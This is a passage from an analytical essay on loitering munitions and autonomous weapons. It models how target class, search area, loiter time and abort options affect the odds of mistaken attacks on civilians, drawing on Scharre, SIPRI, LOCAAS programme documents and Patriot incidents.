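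Identifying the type of an ordinary vehicle does less to establish whether it is a lawful target. Sari observes that a rule classing mobile rocket launchers as military objectives does not determine whether the object a sensor detects is a launcher or a lorry. If it is a lorry, whether it is a lawful target may depend on its load or driver, which may not be visible from outside. Better cameras would reduce confusion between launchers and lorries, but would do much less to distinguish military lorries from civilian ones.

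People are the hardest class of target because the weapon's sensors often cannot detect the facts that make a person a lawful target. In a recorded explanation, Article 36 says that a profile based on body heat could cover any person, while one based on biometric data could be narrower. Neither would show whether someone is fighting. *Target profiles* argues that combatant status changes too easily for outward markers to be reliable, and that a wounded soldier who is no longer fighting could still match the profile. Article 36 (2019) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly on the moral ground that they reduce a person to sensor data. That objection would apply even if the sensor were perfect, but the accident argument is enough by itself to put people at the far end of this range.

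### A correct match can still be a mistake

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar is operating beside a hospital. Its signal is on the list, the seeker identifies it correctly and the weapon hits it. The blast may still harm patients whom the commander never meant to endanger. This would be an unintended engagement, but α doesn't include it because the radar is not a false target.

Kayser and Pletsch mention civilians looking for scrap metal on a destroyed tank, which raises the same difficulty. The wreck may still be shaped like a tank. A strict threshold won't help if the wreck matches well, and neither will narrowing the class from "vehicles" to "tanks".

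Designers could add a test for things the weapon must not attack. *Target profiles* discusses a common proposal, a weapon that does not attack if it detects an ambulance. It objects that such a weapon would protect only what its sensors can recognise, whereas the law presumes objects to be civilian unless there is reason to think otherwise. The test also adds a part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system, and Perrow made this complaint about safeguards in general. If the commander already knows where a hospital is, it is simpler to keep the weapon out of the surrounding area.

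### The effect on Perrow's chart

Narrowing the class of targets moves a search-and-strike weapon towards the linear side of the chart, because fewer kinds of object can trigger an attack. It moves furthest when the test for a target is also simple enough for the crew to understand. Designers can instead narrow the class by combining several sensors, but Kayser and Pletsch point out that this makes it less clear which characteristics trigger an attack. Such a weapon might make fewer mistakes than one with a single sensor, but its crew might be less able to foresee the mistakes it does make.

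Restricting targets hardly changes coupling. Once the weapon has selected something, rightly or wrongly, its dive takes as long as before and the crew has the same means, if any, of stopping it. A strict threshold for selecting targets may keep the weapon circling longer but, as with Harpy NG's extra hours, only a crew with a link to the weapon could use the time.

The class of target does affect coupling if it also determines which attacks need a person's decision. According to Brookings, the US Army introduced such a rule for the Patriot after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. Seventeen years later, crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically still used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radar missiles. The rule puts a human decision between detection and launch for most airborne objects, but only if the software classifies them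 correctly. The Patriot software had mistaken the British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and an American F/A-18, shot down in the same war, for a ballistic missile. Both errors put a friendly aircraft in a class that crews may still engage automatically.

### Does a narrow class invite a larger area?

A commander who trusts a narrow target class may let the weapon search more widely, which could cancel the benefit. Expected false target attacks are roughly α multiplied by the area searched, so if α falls to a fifth and the area grows fivefold, the expected number stays the same. The crew would then be worse off, because α leaves out cases like the radar beside the hospital, and the larger area would contain about five times as many of those if the surroundings are similar throughout.

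Evidence that commanders reason this way is circumstantial. The American HARM missile and Harpy both attack air-defence radars. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives HARM about four and a half minutes of flight and 55 miles of range, against two and a half hours and more than 300 miles for Harpy. Harpy's maker now claims a much longer flight time. Weapons limited to the same narrow class of targets have therefore had both short and very long searches, and Harpy shows that designers will give such a weapon a great deal of freedom. But Harpy NG covers a wider range of signals as well as flying longer, so it is hard to explain its extra endurance as freedom granted in return for a narrower set of targets.

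*Target profiles* argues that cruder profiles may need stricter control over where and how people use the weapon. That is sound, but a better profile doesn't always justify a larger search area, and a strict threshold is a poor substitute for a sensible area. In an example from Kish and colleagues, the target is probably near a known point, but the weapon searches out to ten times the typical error in that position. Without a cap on false target attacks, it attacked its target 61.5% of the time and a false target in nearly all the other cases. When they capped false target attacks at 20% and kept both the area and a constant threshold, it attacked its target less than 6% of the time.

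## Limiting the area it searches

The more ground a weapon searches, the more chances it has to mistake something for a target. The Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), a research programme at CNAS, pointed out that a loitering munition and an ordinary guided missile may have equally sophisticated sensors and software, and differ chiefly in how long they fly and how much ground they cover.

One of its examples is the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on propeller noise. The Wren ran straight for 400 metres before its seeker switched on. Firing it into the open ocean to look for ships would have wasted it, so a submarine crew had to find a ship first and aim at it. A crew can launch a weapon without knowing of a specific target only if the weapon can search a large area.

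### From one square kilometre to a whole search

Jacques worked out how the size of the area changes the odds. His simplest case rests on these assumptions:

- The weapon has one warhead, so its first attack ends the search.
- The area contains one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it.
- False targets lie scattered at random, with the same average density everywhere.
- The weapon passes over each piece of ground once.

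The calculation starts from α, the expected number of false target attacks per square kilometre. Leave the real target out for a moment and divide the area A into n small, equal pieces. The chance of a false target attack in any one piece is about αA/n, so the chance of crossing it without one is 1 − αA/n. Because the scatter is random, the result in one piece has no bearing on the next, and the chance of crossing all n pieces safely is (1 − αA/n)ⁿ. As the pieces shrink, this approaches a simple expression, in which e is about 2.718:

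chance of no false target attack in area A = e^(−αA)

Now put the real target back. The weapon reaches it only if it still has its warhead. If the target lies at the point where the weapon has already searched a square kilometres, the chance of getting there is e^(−αa). The target could be anywhere from the start of the search (a = 0) to the end (a = A), so the overall chance is the average of e^(−αa) over that range:

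chance of reaching the target = (1/A) ∫₀ᴬ e^(−αa) da = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

The chance that the weapon attacks the real target is the chance that it reaches the target multiplied by the chance that it then recognises it, R. The weapon attacks nothing only if it fails to recognise the real target and also mistakes no false target for a real one. The chance of this is (1 − R) × e^(−αA). Kish and colleagues subtract both chances from 1 to get the chance that the weapon attacks a false target.

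### Fifty square kilometres, then five

In this example, α is 0.01, or one expected false target attack per 100 square kilometres, and the weapon recognises the real target 80% of the time. If it searches 50 square kilometres, αA is 0.5 and e^(−0.5) is about 0.607. The chance of reaching the target is (1 − 0.607) / 0.5, or about 0.787, and the chance of attacking it is 0.8 × 0.787, or 63%. The chance of attacking nothing is 0.2 × 0.607, or 12%, which leaves a 25% chance of a false target attack. The table gives the same calculation for a search area of 5 square kilometres.

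| Outcome | 50 km² | 5 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the real target | 63% | 78% |
| Attacks a false target | 25% | 3% |
| Attacks nothing | 12% | 19% |
| Attacks a false target if no real target is there | 39% | 5% |

The bottom row is worse than the second because, when a real target is present, the weapon often uses its warhead on that target before it can attack a false one. If the target has left, or was never there, the weapon keeps searching until it mistakes something else for a target or has covered the whole area. Bad intelligence about the target therefore also raises the danger to everything else in the area.

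Because only the product of area and α matters, one square kilometre around the road junction described earlier, where α was 0.5, has the same odds as the 50 square kilometres above, and so do 100 square kilometres of the desert, where α was 0.005.

For a 50 square kilometre search, Jacques found that the chance of success drops quickly once α passes about 0.01. By his formula, at an α of 0.05 the weapon would attack a false target in 69% of flights and the real one in 29%. He also compared calculations of this kind with a computer simulation, and the results agreed to within 6%. The simulation scattered false targets in much the same way as the formula assumes, so the agreement is a check on the algebra but provides little evidence about real battlefields.

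### The target may be somewhere else

The 5 square kilometre column makes the small area look better than it is, because its figures are calculated as if the target is always inside. Jacques allows for this by multiplying the chance of reaching the target by the chance that the area contains it. If there is a 50% chance that the 50 square kilometres contain the target, the weapon attacks it in 31% of flights and a false target in 32%.

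Searching a smaller area without knowing more about the target makes false target attacks rarer per flight, but a larger share of all attacks. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the 50 square kilometres, and the crew picks 5 of them to search. The weapon then attacks the real target in 8% of flights and a false one in 5%, compared with 25% for false targets in the original search. But false targets now make up 38% of all attacks instead of 28%. A commander who sent ten weapons to cover all ten such boxes should expect nearly twice as many false target attacks as from the single wide search.

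A smaller search area makes each flight safer regardless of what the crew knows. But it makes the attacks more trustworthy only if the crew has some reason to think the target is inside that area.

### Towns, roads and the order of search

Vehicles gather in towns and along roads, so the assumption that false targets are spread evenly fails. Kish and colleagues let the density of false targets vary from place to place, so their model can account for a town if planners know about it. In an example invented to show the effect, a 50 square kilometre area contains a 5 square kilometre town where α is 0.1, with no false targets elsewhere. The average α is still 0.01, and the real target is still equally likely to be anywhere in the area.

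| Search plan | Attacks the real target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town first | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Town last | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| Town left out | 72% | 0% | 28% |

The even scatter gave a 25% chance of a false target attack, which is wrong for all three plans. When the weapon searches the town first, it often uses its warhead on a false target before reaching the countryside, where the real target is nine times as likely to be. Leaving the town out lowers the chance of success by six percentage points compared with searching it last, but removes the false target attacks. Real countryside has some lorries in it, so the benefit would be smaller in practice, but this is still a strong argument for excluding towns from the search area. If no real target is present, any search that includes the town has a 39% chance of ending in a false target attack, whatever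 the order.

An average can also conceal the risk from clusters of false targets that planners don't know about. Suppose half of all 50 square kilometre areas contain no false targets and the other half contain twice the usual number. With no real target present, weapons sent to these areas would attack a false target in 32% of flights overall, lower than the 39% if false targets were scattered evenly. But the chance is zero in half of the areas and 63% in the others, and a commander who knows only the average cannot tell which kind the weapon is about to search.

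### When the weapon leaves its area

A boundary on a map can limit where a weapon goes only if the weapon can determine its own position. Weapons that fly themselves to their search area, such as Harpy, often rely on GPS, whose signals an enemy can jam or fake. Many weapons also carry an inertial system, which calculates position from the weapon's measured movements, but its errors build up over time.

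If such an error shifts the whole search 500 metres to one side, about 7% of the search falls outside a square area of 50 square kilometres, compared with about 22% for a square of 5 square kilometres. The total area searched by mistake is still greater with the larger square. But a crew that chose the smaller one probably did so because they had checked it carefully, and over a fifth of the search now covers ground they may not have checked.

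They could also check a 500-metre margin on every side. That would increase the area they must study by about 30% for the large square and more than double it for the small one. The benefit of a tight boundary therefore depends on good navigation.

A crew may not notice that a weapon has miscalculated its position. If their screen shows the position the weapon reports, the weapon will appear to be inside its boundary even when it is outside. Perrow listed this kind of indirect information among the marks of a complex system. Live video might reveal the error if the operator knows the area well enough to see that the roads are wrong.

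The boundary can also fail even when navigation is perfect, because a seeker that looks ahead or to the side can detect objects outside the area. Limiting where the weapon flies doesn't limit what it strikes unless the software also calculates the target's position and checks that it is inside the boundary.

### LOCAAS, a weapon built for wide search

The United States spent years developing the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition for the kind of search that Jacques analysed. Aircraft would release it far from its targets. It carried a laser radar, which measures an object's shape in three dimensions, and software to pick out missile launchers, air-defence systems and armoured vehicles. In *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, a thesis from the school where Jacques taught, Gillen (2001) called it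 the Air Force's primary wide-area search munition in laboratory development.

The programme's *Supplemental Information Annex*, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, lists requirements including a range of more than 100 km, a search area of more than 50 square kilometres and at least 30 minutes' endurance. The weapon had to search an average of at least 4 square kilometres a minute. At that rate, searching 50 square kilometres would take about twelve and a half minutes. Gillen estimated that such a weapon sees a strip about half a mile wide. At that width, it would fly roughly 62 km back and forth to cover the area.

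Other documents give larger areas. FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres, for one weapon. A weapon searching at the required rate would cover close to that area in 30 minutes, so the figure may be based on a weapon that starts searching soon after release. With an α of 0.01 and an 80% chance of recognition, a search of 113 square kilometres would end in an attack on the real target 48% of the time and on a false one 46% of the time.

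Designers wanted such large areas because mobile missile launchers can drive away before the weapon arrives. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a test in which LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, or about 300 km/h. At that speed it would need 20 minutes to fly 100 km. In that time, a launcher moving at 30 km/h could reach any point within 10 km of its last known position, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. FAS's *Critical Targets*, a slide promoting the weapon, says a group of four can search up to 100 square nautical miles, about 343 square kilometres, and gives fleeing launchers as the reason.

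The programme's managers knew false targets would be a problem. FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* notes that wide-area search would need advanced recognition software to limit false alarms. The annex names the laser seeker and this software as the riskiest part of the project. Its false target attack rate is essentially Jacques's α, and military vehicles outside the mission's target list also count as false targets.

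The annex also asked for test scenarios covering three kinds of mission in each of Southwest Asia, North East Asia and Eastern Europe. Each scenario had to state the density and type of other objects in the area. In one planned flight test, the weapon had to find a Scud launcher among other vehicles, including a bus. The rate the software had to achieve is in a classified appendix, so outsiders cannot calculate what rate of mistaken attacks the Air Force was willing to accept.

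LOCAAS never got beyond research and development. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates the programme from 1990 to 2007. It attributes the cancellation of several such weapons to cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting, and adds that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Late in the programme, engineers added a satellite link. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) reported that an operator could use the link to monitor several weapons and redirect them after release.

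Adding the link fits SIPRI's account of a customer uneasy about losing control, but the link also let the weapons serve as reconnaissance drones, which Savage and colleagues present as a benefit in its own right. The cancellation shows that some officers distrusted the idea, but it is weaker evidence about accidents, because LOCAAS never flew in combat and its false target attack rate there is unknown.

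Recognition software has since improved greatly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* in 2026 that a loitering munition could now fly to an area, switch on its seeker and look for Russian tanks, using an algorithm trained on a very good set of images. But better software doesn't reduce the number of lorries in an area, and planners must still estimate that number.

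### The effect on Perrow's chart

Enlarging the search area moves a weapon towards the complex side of the chart. A larger area contains more objects that can trigger an attack, and probably more kinds of them. The planners also know less about each place. If they have ten hours to study images, they can spend two hours on each square kilometre of a 5-square-kilometre area, but only twelve minutes on each if the area is 50 square kilometres.

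The prediction of a false target attack in 39% of flights is only as good as the estimate of α, which becomes harder to check as the search area grows. In a small area, planners may be able to replace the estimate with a list, such as two farms, a bus depot and a road that is busy in the mornings. In a large area, they have to assume that the places they haven't studied resemble those they have. The town in the earlier example would be on the list for a small area but could easily go unnoticed in the average for a large one. Someone who takes Perrow strictly might object that a larger αA only makes a familiar error more frequent, because planners who expect false target attacks can hardly call one unforeseen, but that objection depends on the estimate of α being right.

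What a search area contains affects complexity at least as much as its size. SIPRI suggested that diplomats discussing loitering munitions consider the "nature and complexity" of the area. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) makes a similar point about attacks on land, where uncertainty about when and where a weapon will strike combines with a large number and variety of civilians and objects. The report suggests this is why many current loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval. The open sea usually has far fewer objects, though a shipping lane or fishing ground can be crowded. The United States fielded a loitering anti-ship missile, a version of the Tomahawk, in the 1980s, according to the Project on Ethical Autonomy.

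Like the target class, the search area does not directly affect coupling unless it extends beyond the range of the crew's radio. A ground antenna needs a fairly clear line of sight to the weapon, and a weapon flying at 200 metres drops below the horizon at roughly 60 to 70 km, or sooner if there are hills. Beyond that distance, the crew can no longer correct a wrong choice of target, and the weapon becomes as tightly coupled as one that never had a radio link.

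The distance to the far edge of the search area affects contact with the weapon more than the area's size does. A crew can stay in contact with a weapon searching 50 square kilometres nearby but lose contact with one searching 5 square kilometres behind a ridge. A satellite link like the one tested on LOCAAS works beyond the horizon, though an enemy may be able to jam that too. The crew of a Harpy without a data link has no contact with it in flight, so a larger area adds complexity but doesn't tighten coupling.

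## Limiting how long it stays in the air

A longer flight makes a mistaken attack more likely because the weapon can search more ground, and because people and vehicles have more time to move into the area after the commander last looked at it. The added risk from searching more ground weakens once the weapon has covered its whole area, but people and vehicles can keep moving in for as long as it stays up.

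### Searching the same ground again

The area a weapon covers is its speed times the width of the strip its sensor sees times the time it spends searching. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) used this rule to model persistent area denial, in which a military keeps weapons over an area so that the enemy cannot safely use it. The flight to the area uses fuel but doesn't count as search time. Northrop Grumman's single-use Lumberjack drone can either fly several hundred miles or loiter for two hours, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Northrop Grumman Lumberjack Drone Proposes a Path to Cutting Long-Range Munition Costs*.

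A weapon that flies at 120 km/h and scans a strip 500 metres wide covers 60 square kilometres an hour, so it can search a 50 square kilometre area in 50 minutes. If it can search for nine hours, it has time for ten complete passes.

The formula for a whole search gives the odds for one pass, but the risk from the other nine is harder to judge. If the software always classified the same lorry the same way, later passes would add no risk from lorries that were there at the start. But the angle and the light change, so each new view is another chance for a mistake. If the looks were independent, a lorry with a 10% chance of passing the test on one look would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. They are not independent, so the true figure should be between 10% and 65%.

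Extra looks can also prevent mistakes, as when a second weapon has to confirm a target before the first attacks. Schulz notes that the weapons then search less ground, because they keep turning back, and miss more real targets. A single weapon with hours of flight time to spare could also take second looks. So long endurance can be useful even without an operator, provided the designers use some of it for checking targets.

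Schulz's models end when the weapon has covered the area once, and they treat every target and false target as stationary. Those assumptions were reasonable for his purpose of testing simulation software, but they leave out most of the risk of loitering.

### Arrivals after the last look

Suppose that a mistakable object, such as a civilian lorry, enters the search area once every ten hours on average. The rate r is then 0.1 an hour, a figure invented for this example. If arrivals are random and independent, the calculation works as it did for area, with time in place of square kilometres:

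chance of at least one arrival in T hours = 1 − e^(−rT)

The table applies this to the flight time of HARM, the American anti-radar missile, and to an older and a newer figure for Harpy's flight time. The last column assumes that the commander's most recent pictures were six hours old at launch.

| Flight time | Chance of an arrival, area checked at launch | Chance of an arrival, area checked six hours earlier |
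|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 0.75% | 46% |
| 2.5 hours | 22% | 57% |
| 9 hours | 59% | 78% |

An arrival is about 79 times as likely with the longest flight as with the shortest when the pictures are fresh, but less than twice as likely when they are six hours old. Some of the earlier arrivals will have driven away by launch, so the last column somewhat overstates the danger, but a short flight still does little good if the pictures are old.

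The weapon might not attack every new arrival. If it found and attacked one in ten of these objects, the chance of a mistaken attack on one would be 8.6% over nine hours, 2.5% over two and a half hours and less than 0.1% over four and a half minutes.

The longer a munition loiters, the more likely it is to find vehicles that enter its search area, including ones that aren't targets. In the early 2000s, US Air Force researchers proposed a small propeller-driven munition called LOCPAD that would loiter for more than 12 hours. They calculated that 32 of them could watch a 14 by 14 km square so closely that a missile launcher driving at 60 km/h could not get out unseen, and the same would be true of an ordinary lorry. If ten lorries an hour drove into that square and the software mistook one in a hundred for a launcher, it would make an average of 1.2 such mistakes in 12 hours. But the design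 included a data link so that an operator could examine an image and decide whether to attack.

Real traffic varies with the time of day, and it can arrive in groups, as when a column of refugees takes a new road. Suppose the rate is 0.02 arrivals an hour at night and 0.4 an hour after 6 a.m. A nine-hour flight that starts at 10 p.m. then has a 43% chance of at least one arrival, while one that starts at 2 a.m. has an 87% chance. Setting a clock time at which a weapon must stop searching may therefore be as useful as limiting the number of hours it can search.

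A longer flight can also weaken the limit on search area if jamming leaves the weapon without GPS. If its navigation error grew by 500 metres an hour, the weapon would be 4.5 kilometres off course after nine hours, and nearly two-thirds of the area it searched would lie outside its assigned square of 50 square kilometres.

A longer flight time moves a weapon towards the complex side of Perrow's chart, even if its search area stays the same size. Planners who know the area well can list its farms and roads, but not everything that might happen there in the next nine hours, such as a ceasefire or an advance by their own troops.

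### HARM and Harpy

Scharre compared HARM and Harpy to show how a weapon's freedom in time and space affects risk. He assumed the weapons had the same type of sensor and the same targeting software, then asked what would happen if the software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

Not much can go wrong with HARM. The crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful. It could hit the wrong object only if that object were in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. If one missile goes astray, the crew can stop firing.

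By Scharre's figures, Harpy flies over 33 times as long as HARM, and it searches a wide area. Both make it more likely to encounter something its software misidentifies. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, and the crew launching them can stop sending more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

Scharre then imagined two radar-hunting drones that fire missiles and fly home. The semi-autonomous one searches as widely as a Harpy, but when it finds a radar it sends the details to a remote operator, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and waits for approval. The fully autonomous one attacks without an operator's approval.

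| Weapon | Who approves the specific target | What a targeting failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM | The crew, before launch | One strike near the intended radar |
| Harpy | Nobody | One strike anywhere in the search area |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator, before each missile | One stray missile before the operator halts the attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone | Nobody | Repeated strikes until the missiles run out |

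How long a weapon may attack without further approval matters more than how long it flies. The two drones are a better test of this than HARM and Harpy, which also differ greatly in how much ground they search. Both drones could stay up for many hours, and Scharre suggests 8 to 24 for the autonomous one, yet he puts the semi-autonomous drone's risk close to HARM's. The semi-autonomous drone's missile is allowed to attack only one approved radar, and only for a short time.

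A Harpy crew, unlike a HARM crew, cannot check before launch whether the radar the weapon will hit is in a town. Scharre still equates launching a Harpy with deciding to use lethal force. The crew can't get the weapon back, so it has no reason to send one on patrol. But a government might send a drone that can return to patrol a tense border before any fighting had begun, and if the drone were fully autonomous, its software could in effect start the war. Being able to recover a weapon makes it less wasteful to launch one and not use it, but it may also encourage people to launch armed weapons earlier in a crisis.

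### How a commander's judgement ages

A commander who launches a weapon without a communications link must judge a future attack from the information available at launch. SIPRI (2020), in a report produced with the ICRC, calls the gap between activating a weapon and its use of force "temporal distancing". The gap can last hours, or months for some weapons. SIPRI dates the attack from activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. This fits Scharre's view of a Harpy launch. Others date the attack from when the weapon detects or selects a target.

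If the attack begins at activation, the commander's assumptions have to remain valid for the whole flight. How long they are likely to remain valid depends on the target. A warship is military by nature, and that will not change during a nine-hour flight. A house that enemy soldiers are using may stop being a lawful target as soon as they leave, and a bridge may lose its military value when the front moves. SIPRI also gives the case of civilians moving close to an unchanged target. A reasonable time limit for a weapon that attacks warships at sea could therefore be far too long for one that attacks vehicles near a town.

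SIPRI concludes that users need to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings, because circumstances might change. Some experts whose views the report describes expect better technology to reduce the need for such control. But better recognition would not help if the soldiers had left the house and the weapon's sensors could not detect that they had gone.

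Replacing one long flight with several short ones gives the commander more chances to reconsider. In the arrival example, an average of 0.9 mistakable objects enter the area in nine hours, whether one weapon covers the whole period or three cover three hours each. If the objects stay, the single long flight exposes each one to the weapon for an average of four and a half hours. With three flights, if someone checks the area again before each launch, the average time before anyone could notice the object is an hour and a half. But the military may use up three weapons instead of one.

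### Time to check, or a long commitment

Longer flight time loosens coupling if the crew has a working link to the weapon, and tightens it if they don't. With a link, the crew can wait when a lorry parks beside the target, keeping the weapon circling until the lorry leaves. TWZ's *Marines Betting Big On “Critical” Air-Launched Swarming Drones* notes that many loitering munitions send video until the moment of impact, which lets operators wave off a strike if bystanders suddenly appear. A weapon with hours of fuel left can then wait for a better moment.

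The crew has less slack as the fuel runs down. If a weapon that cannot return has five minutes of fuel left, the crew will soon lose it whether or not they attack, which could tempt them to accept a target they would have rejected earlier.

The link's usefulness also depends on the operator, and people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention. SIPRI quotes an American officer who had commanded Patriot batteries, asking how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have been inattentive for hours may need time to work out what they are looking at, and they have little time once the weapon is diving. The report adds that people stay more alert when they are actively searching. A Harop operator who has to find the target in the video may therefore cope better with a long flight than a supervisor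 who only has to veto the software's choices.

More staff would help. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research SIPRI cites, proposed one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and a safety officer. That makes three people if a loitering munition counts as one vehicle with one payload. A nine-hour flight in three-hour shifts would need nine people, which a small unit would struggle to provide. Murphy and Burke meant this as a safe ratio, and many crews presumably manage with fewer.

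Without a link to the weapon, extra flight time gives the crew no slack. If they launch a weapon that can fly for nine hours and learn ten minutes later that its seeker has a flaw, they can cancel further launches, but this weapon may keep searching for another eight hours and fifty minutes. The loiter limit is then the longest time the error can go uncorrected, which makes it the crew's second most important control, after the launch area.

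Such a weapon can also endanger the side that launched it. John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher cited by Scharre, likened malfunctioning autonomous weapons that ignore commands to "accidental mining". Even if none had attacked anything by mistake, friendly troops might have to stay out of the area until the weapons had come down, so each hour of loiter time could delay them by an hour.

### When the search finds nothing

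A flying weapon eventually runs out of fuel, so its designers have to decide what happens to the warhead. LOCAAS was supposed to destroy itself if it found no target, to keep its technology out of enemy hands. Self-destruction in the air also guarantees that the search ends, but fragments fall on whatever is underneath, and an area that was safe at launch may have people in it hours later.

LOCPAD's designers proposed that it end its flight by either destroying itself in the air or attacking the nearest target of opportunity. Attacking makes some military sense, since the weapon would otherwise be wasted, but it is a poor rule for avoiding accidents because the attack would come when the commander's information is oldest. An operator could check the choice if the link still worked, but otherwise a preference for using the weapon over wasting it would be built into its software.

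Crashing at a preset point, as Harpy NG can, is safer if that point is empty ground. A small patch of marsh should get far fewer visitors than a whole search area, and planners can examine it closely. They still need to allow for a headwind or navigation error that keeps the weapon from getting there, and it has to leave the search area with enough fuel for the journey.

Some weapons can return and land, with or without a parachute. The manufacturer Teledyne FLIR Defense argued in a 2025 white paper that munitions its customers can safely recover and reuse are a strong alternative to one-way attack drones (ASDNews, *Recoverable Loitering Munitions*, 2025). The company has an interest in saying so, but operators who could recover a weapon would be much less tempted to strike something before the fuel runs out. Recovery would also make a series of short flights cheaper. But it brings an explosive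 warhead back to the people who launched it, so they need a reliable way to make it safe before it lands.

Any of these endings can fail and leave an unexploded weapon on the ground. The US military's Gator mines, which aircraft scatter, have timers that should destroy them after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The timers sometimes fail, so troops crossing an old Gator minefield still need mine-clearing equipment. A loitering munition that crashes without exploding leaves only one warhead, but if the crew had no link to it, they may not know where it came down.

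## Calling off an attack

Manufacturers use "abort" and "wave-off" for actions ranging from turning a weapon back before it reaches its search area to pulling it out of a dive two seconds before impact. The later a crew calls off the attack, the more the abort depends on a quick operator and a working radio.

### From recall to disarming

The table lists the forms of abort in order of how late in an attack they work. Most of the examples come from Watts and Bode, whose catalogue largely repeats manufacturers' claims. The Tomahawk cruise missile example comes from Cummings (2004), *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, which describes a simulator for a version that operators can redirect in flight.

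| Form of abort | When it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | On the way to the search area, or while circling | Hero-120, which can return to a recovery area |
| Change of target | Until the dive begins, and after a wave-off | Tactical Tomahawk, Harop, Switchblade 600 |
| Refusal or veto | After someone or something has picked a target, before the dive | Mini Harpy, Switchblade 600 |
| Breaking off the dive | Until seconds before impact | SkyStriker, Harop, Hero-120, Switchblade 600 |
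| Disarming the warhead | Until just before impact | None of these weapons |

Recall gives a crew minutes rather than seconds to call off an attack, and it is most valuable when several weapons share a flaw. If the first one hits the wrong thing, the crew may still have time to recall the rest. Scharre thinks Patriot crews limited the damage in a similar way in 2003. They failed to prevent the friendly-fire deaths, but they regained control quickly and stopped single mistakes from becoming a long series.

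If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval keeps circling, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead. A slow operator therefore makes the crew miss a target in the first case and may let the weapon kill a bystander in the second. IAI's Mini Harpy, which carries both a radar seeker and cameras, can work by approval. Its seeker finds a transmitter and points the camera at it, and the operator looks at the picture before deciding whether to approve the attack.

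Manufacturers make their boldest claims about breaking off a dive. Elbit, the maker of SkyStriker, says the operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. MBDA advertised Britain's Fire Shadow as able to divert at the last moment if non-combatants appeared, but Britain cancelled the programme without using the weapon in combat. The defence news site The War Zone (TWZ) reported that US Marines in a helicopter flew attack-and-abort runs with a Hero-400EC over San Clemente Island in California. This is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, though aborting on a planned run is easier than reacting to a surprise.

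The last resort would be to disarm the weapon. The closest feature is on the Switchblade 600, though it arms the weapon rather than disarming it. AeroVironment says a person must complete an arming sequence, which confirms the target, before a strike. Even a disarmed weapon can kill. Without the blast and fragments, a 135 kg Harop diving at 300 km/h would still hit with about the energy of a 1.2-tonne car at 100 km/h.

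### A twelve-second dive

An abort works only if the operator can notice the problem, decide what to do and transmit the command before the weapon arrives. A weapon diving at 300 km/h from 1 km away arrives in 12 seconds.

The radio link takes up part of that time. Drone crews in Ukraine contend with signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Those drones are small and cheap, and a better radio may be faster. If it takes three seconds in total to receive the picture and send the command, nine seconds remain.

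A case from the Kosovo war suggests how long a person can take to call off an attack. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched an AGM-130, a missile that an officer in the aircraft steers using its infrared camera, at the supposed location of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the officer steered the missile into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed an unmistakable church and nothing that was clearly a radar. Scharre tells the story to show what a person can contribute. It also shows that a trained officer took nine seconds to divert the missile, even though he was already steering it and looking at the right picture.

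With those values, the margin is 12 − 3 − 9 = 0 seconds, so the command arrives at the same moment as the weapon. This may be slightly pessimistic, because the nine seconds may already include some delay in the AGM-130's own link. Even an operator who took four seconds would have only five seconds left.

The result depends a good deal on speed. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, gives cruising speeds of 150 to 600 km/h. Dives may be faster, but this range is a useful guide.

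| Speed | Time to cover 1 km | Left after a 3 s delay and a 4 s reaction | Left after a 3 s delay and a 9 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km/h | 24 s | 17 s | 12 s |
| 300 km/h | 12 s | 5 s | 0 s |
| 600 km/h | 6 s | Too late by 1 s | Too late by 6 s |

The weapon also needs time to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at twice the acceleration of gravity, it will move about 40 metres off its path in two seconds and about 245 metres in five. An abort two seconds before impact might therefore save the people inside a building but still endanger people in the street.

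The operator can call off an attack only if enough time remains when the problem becomes visible, which may be well after the dive begins. With a three-second delay, a four-second reaction and two seconds to turn, the operator can't respond in time to anything that appears in the last nine seconds. Someone who walks into view four seconds into a twelve-second dive has appeared too late, because only eight seconds remain. Most of the checking therefore has to happen while the weapon is still circling.

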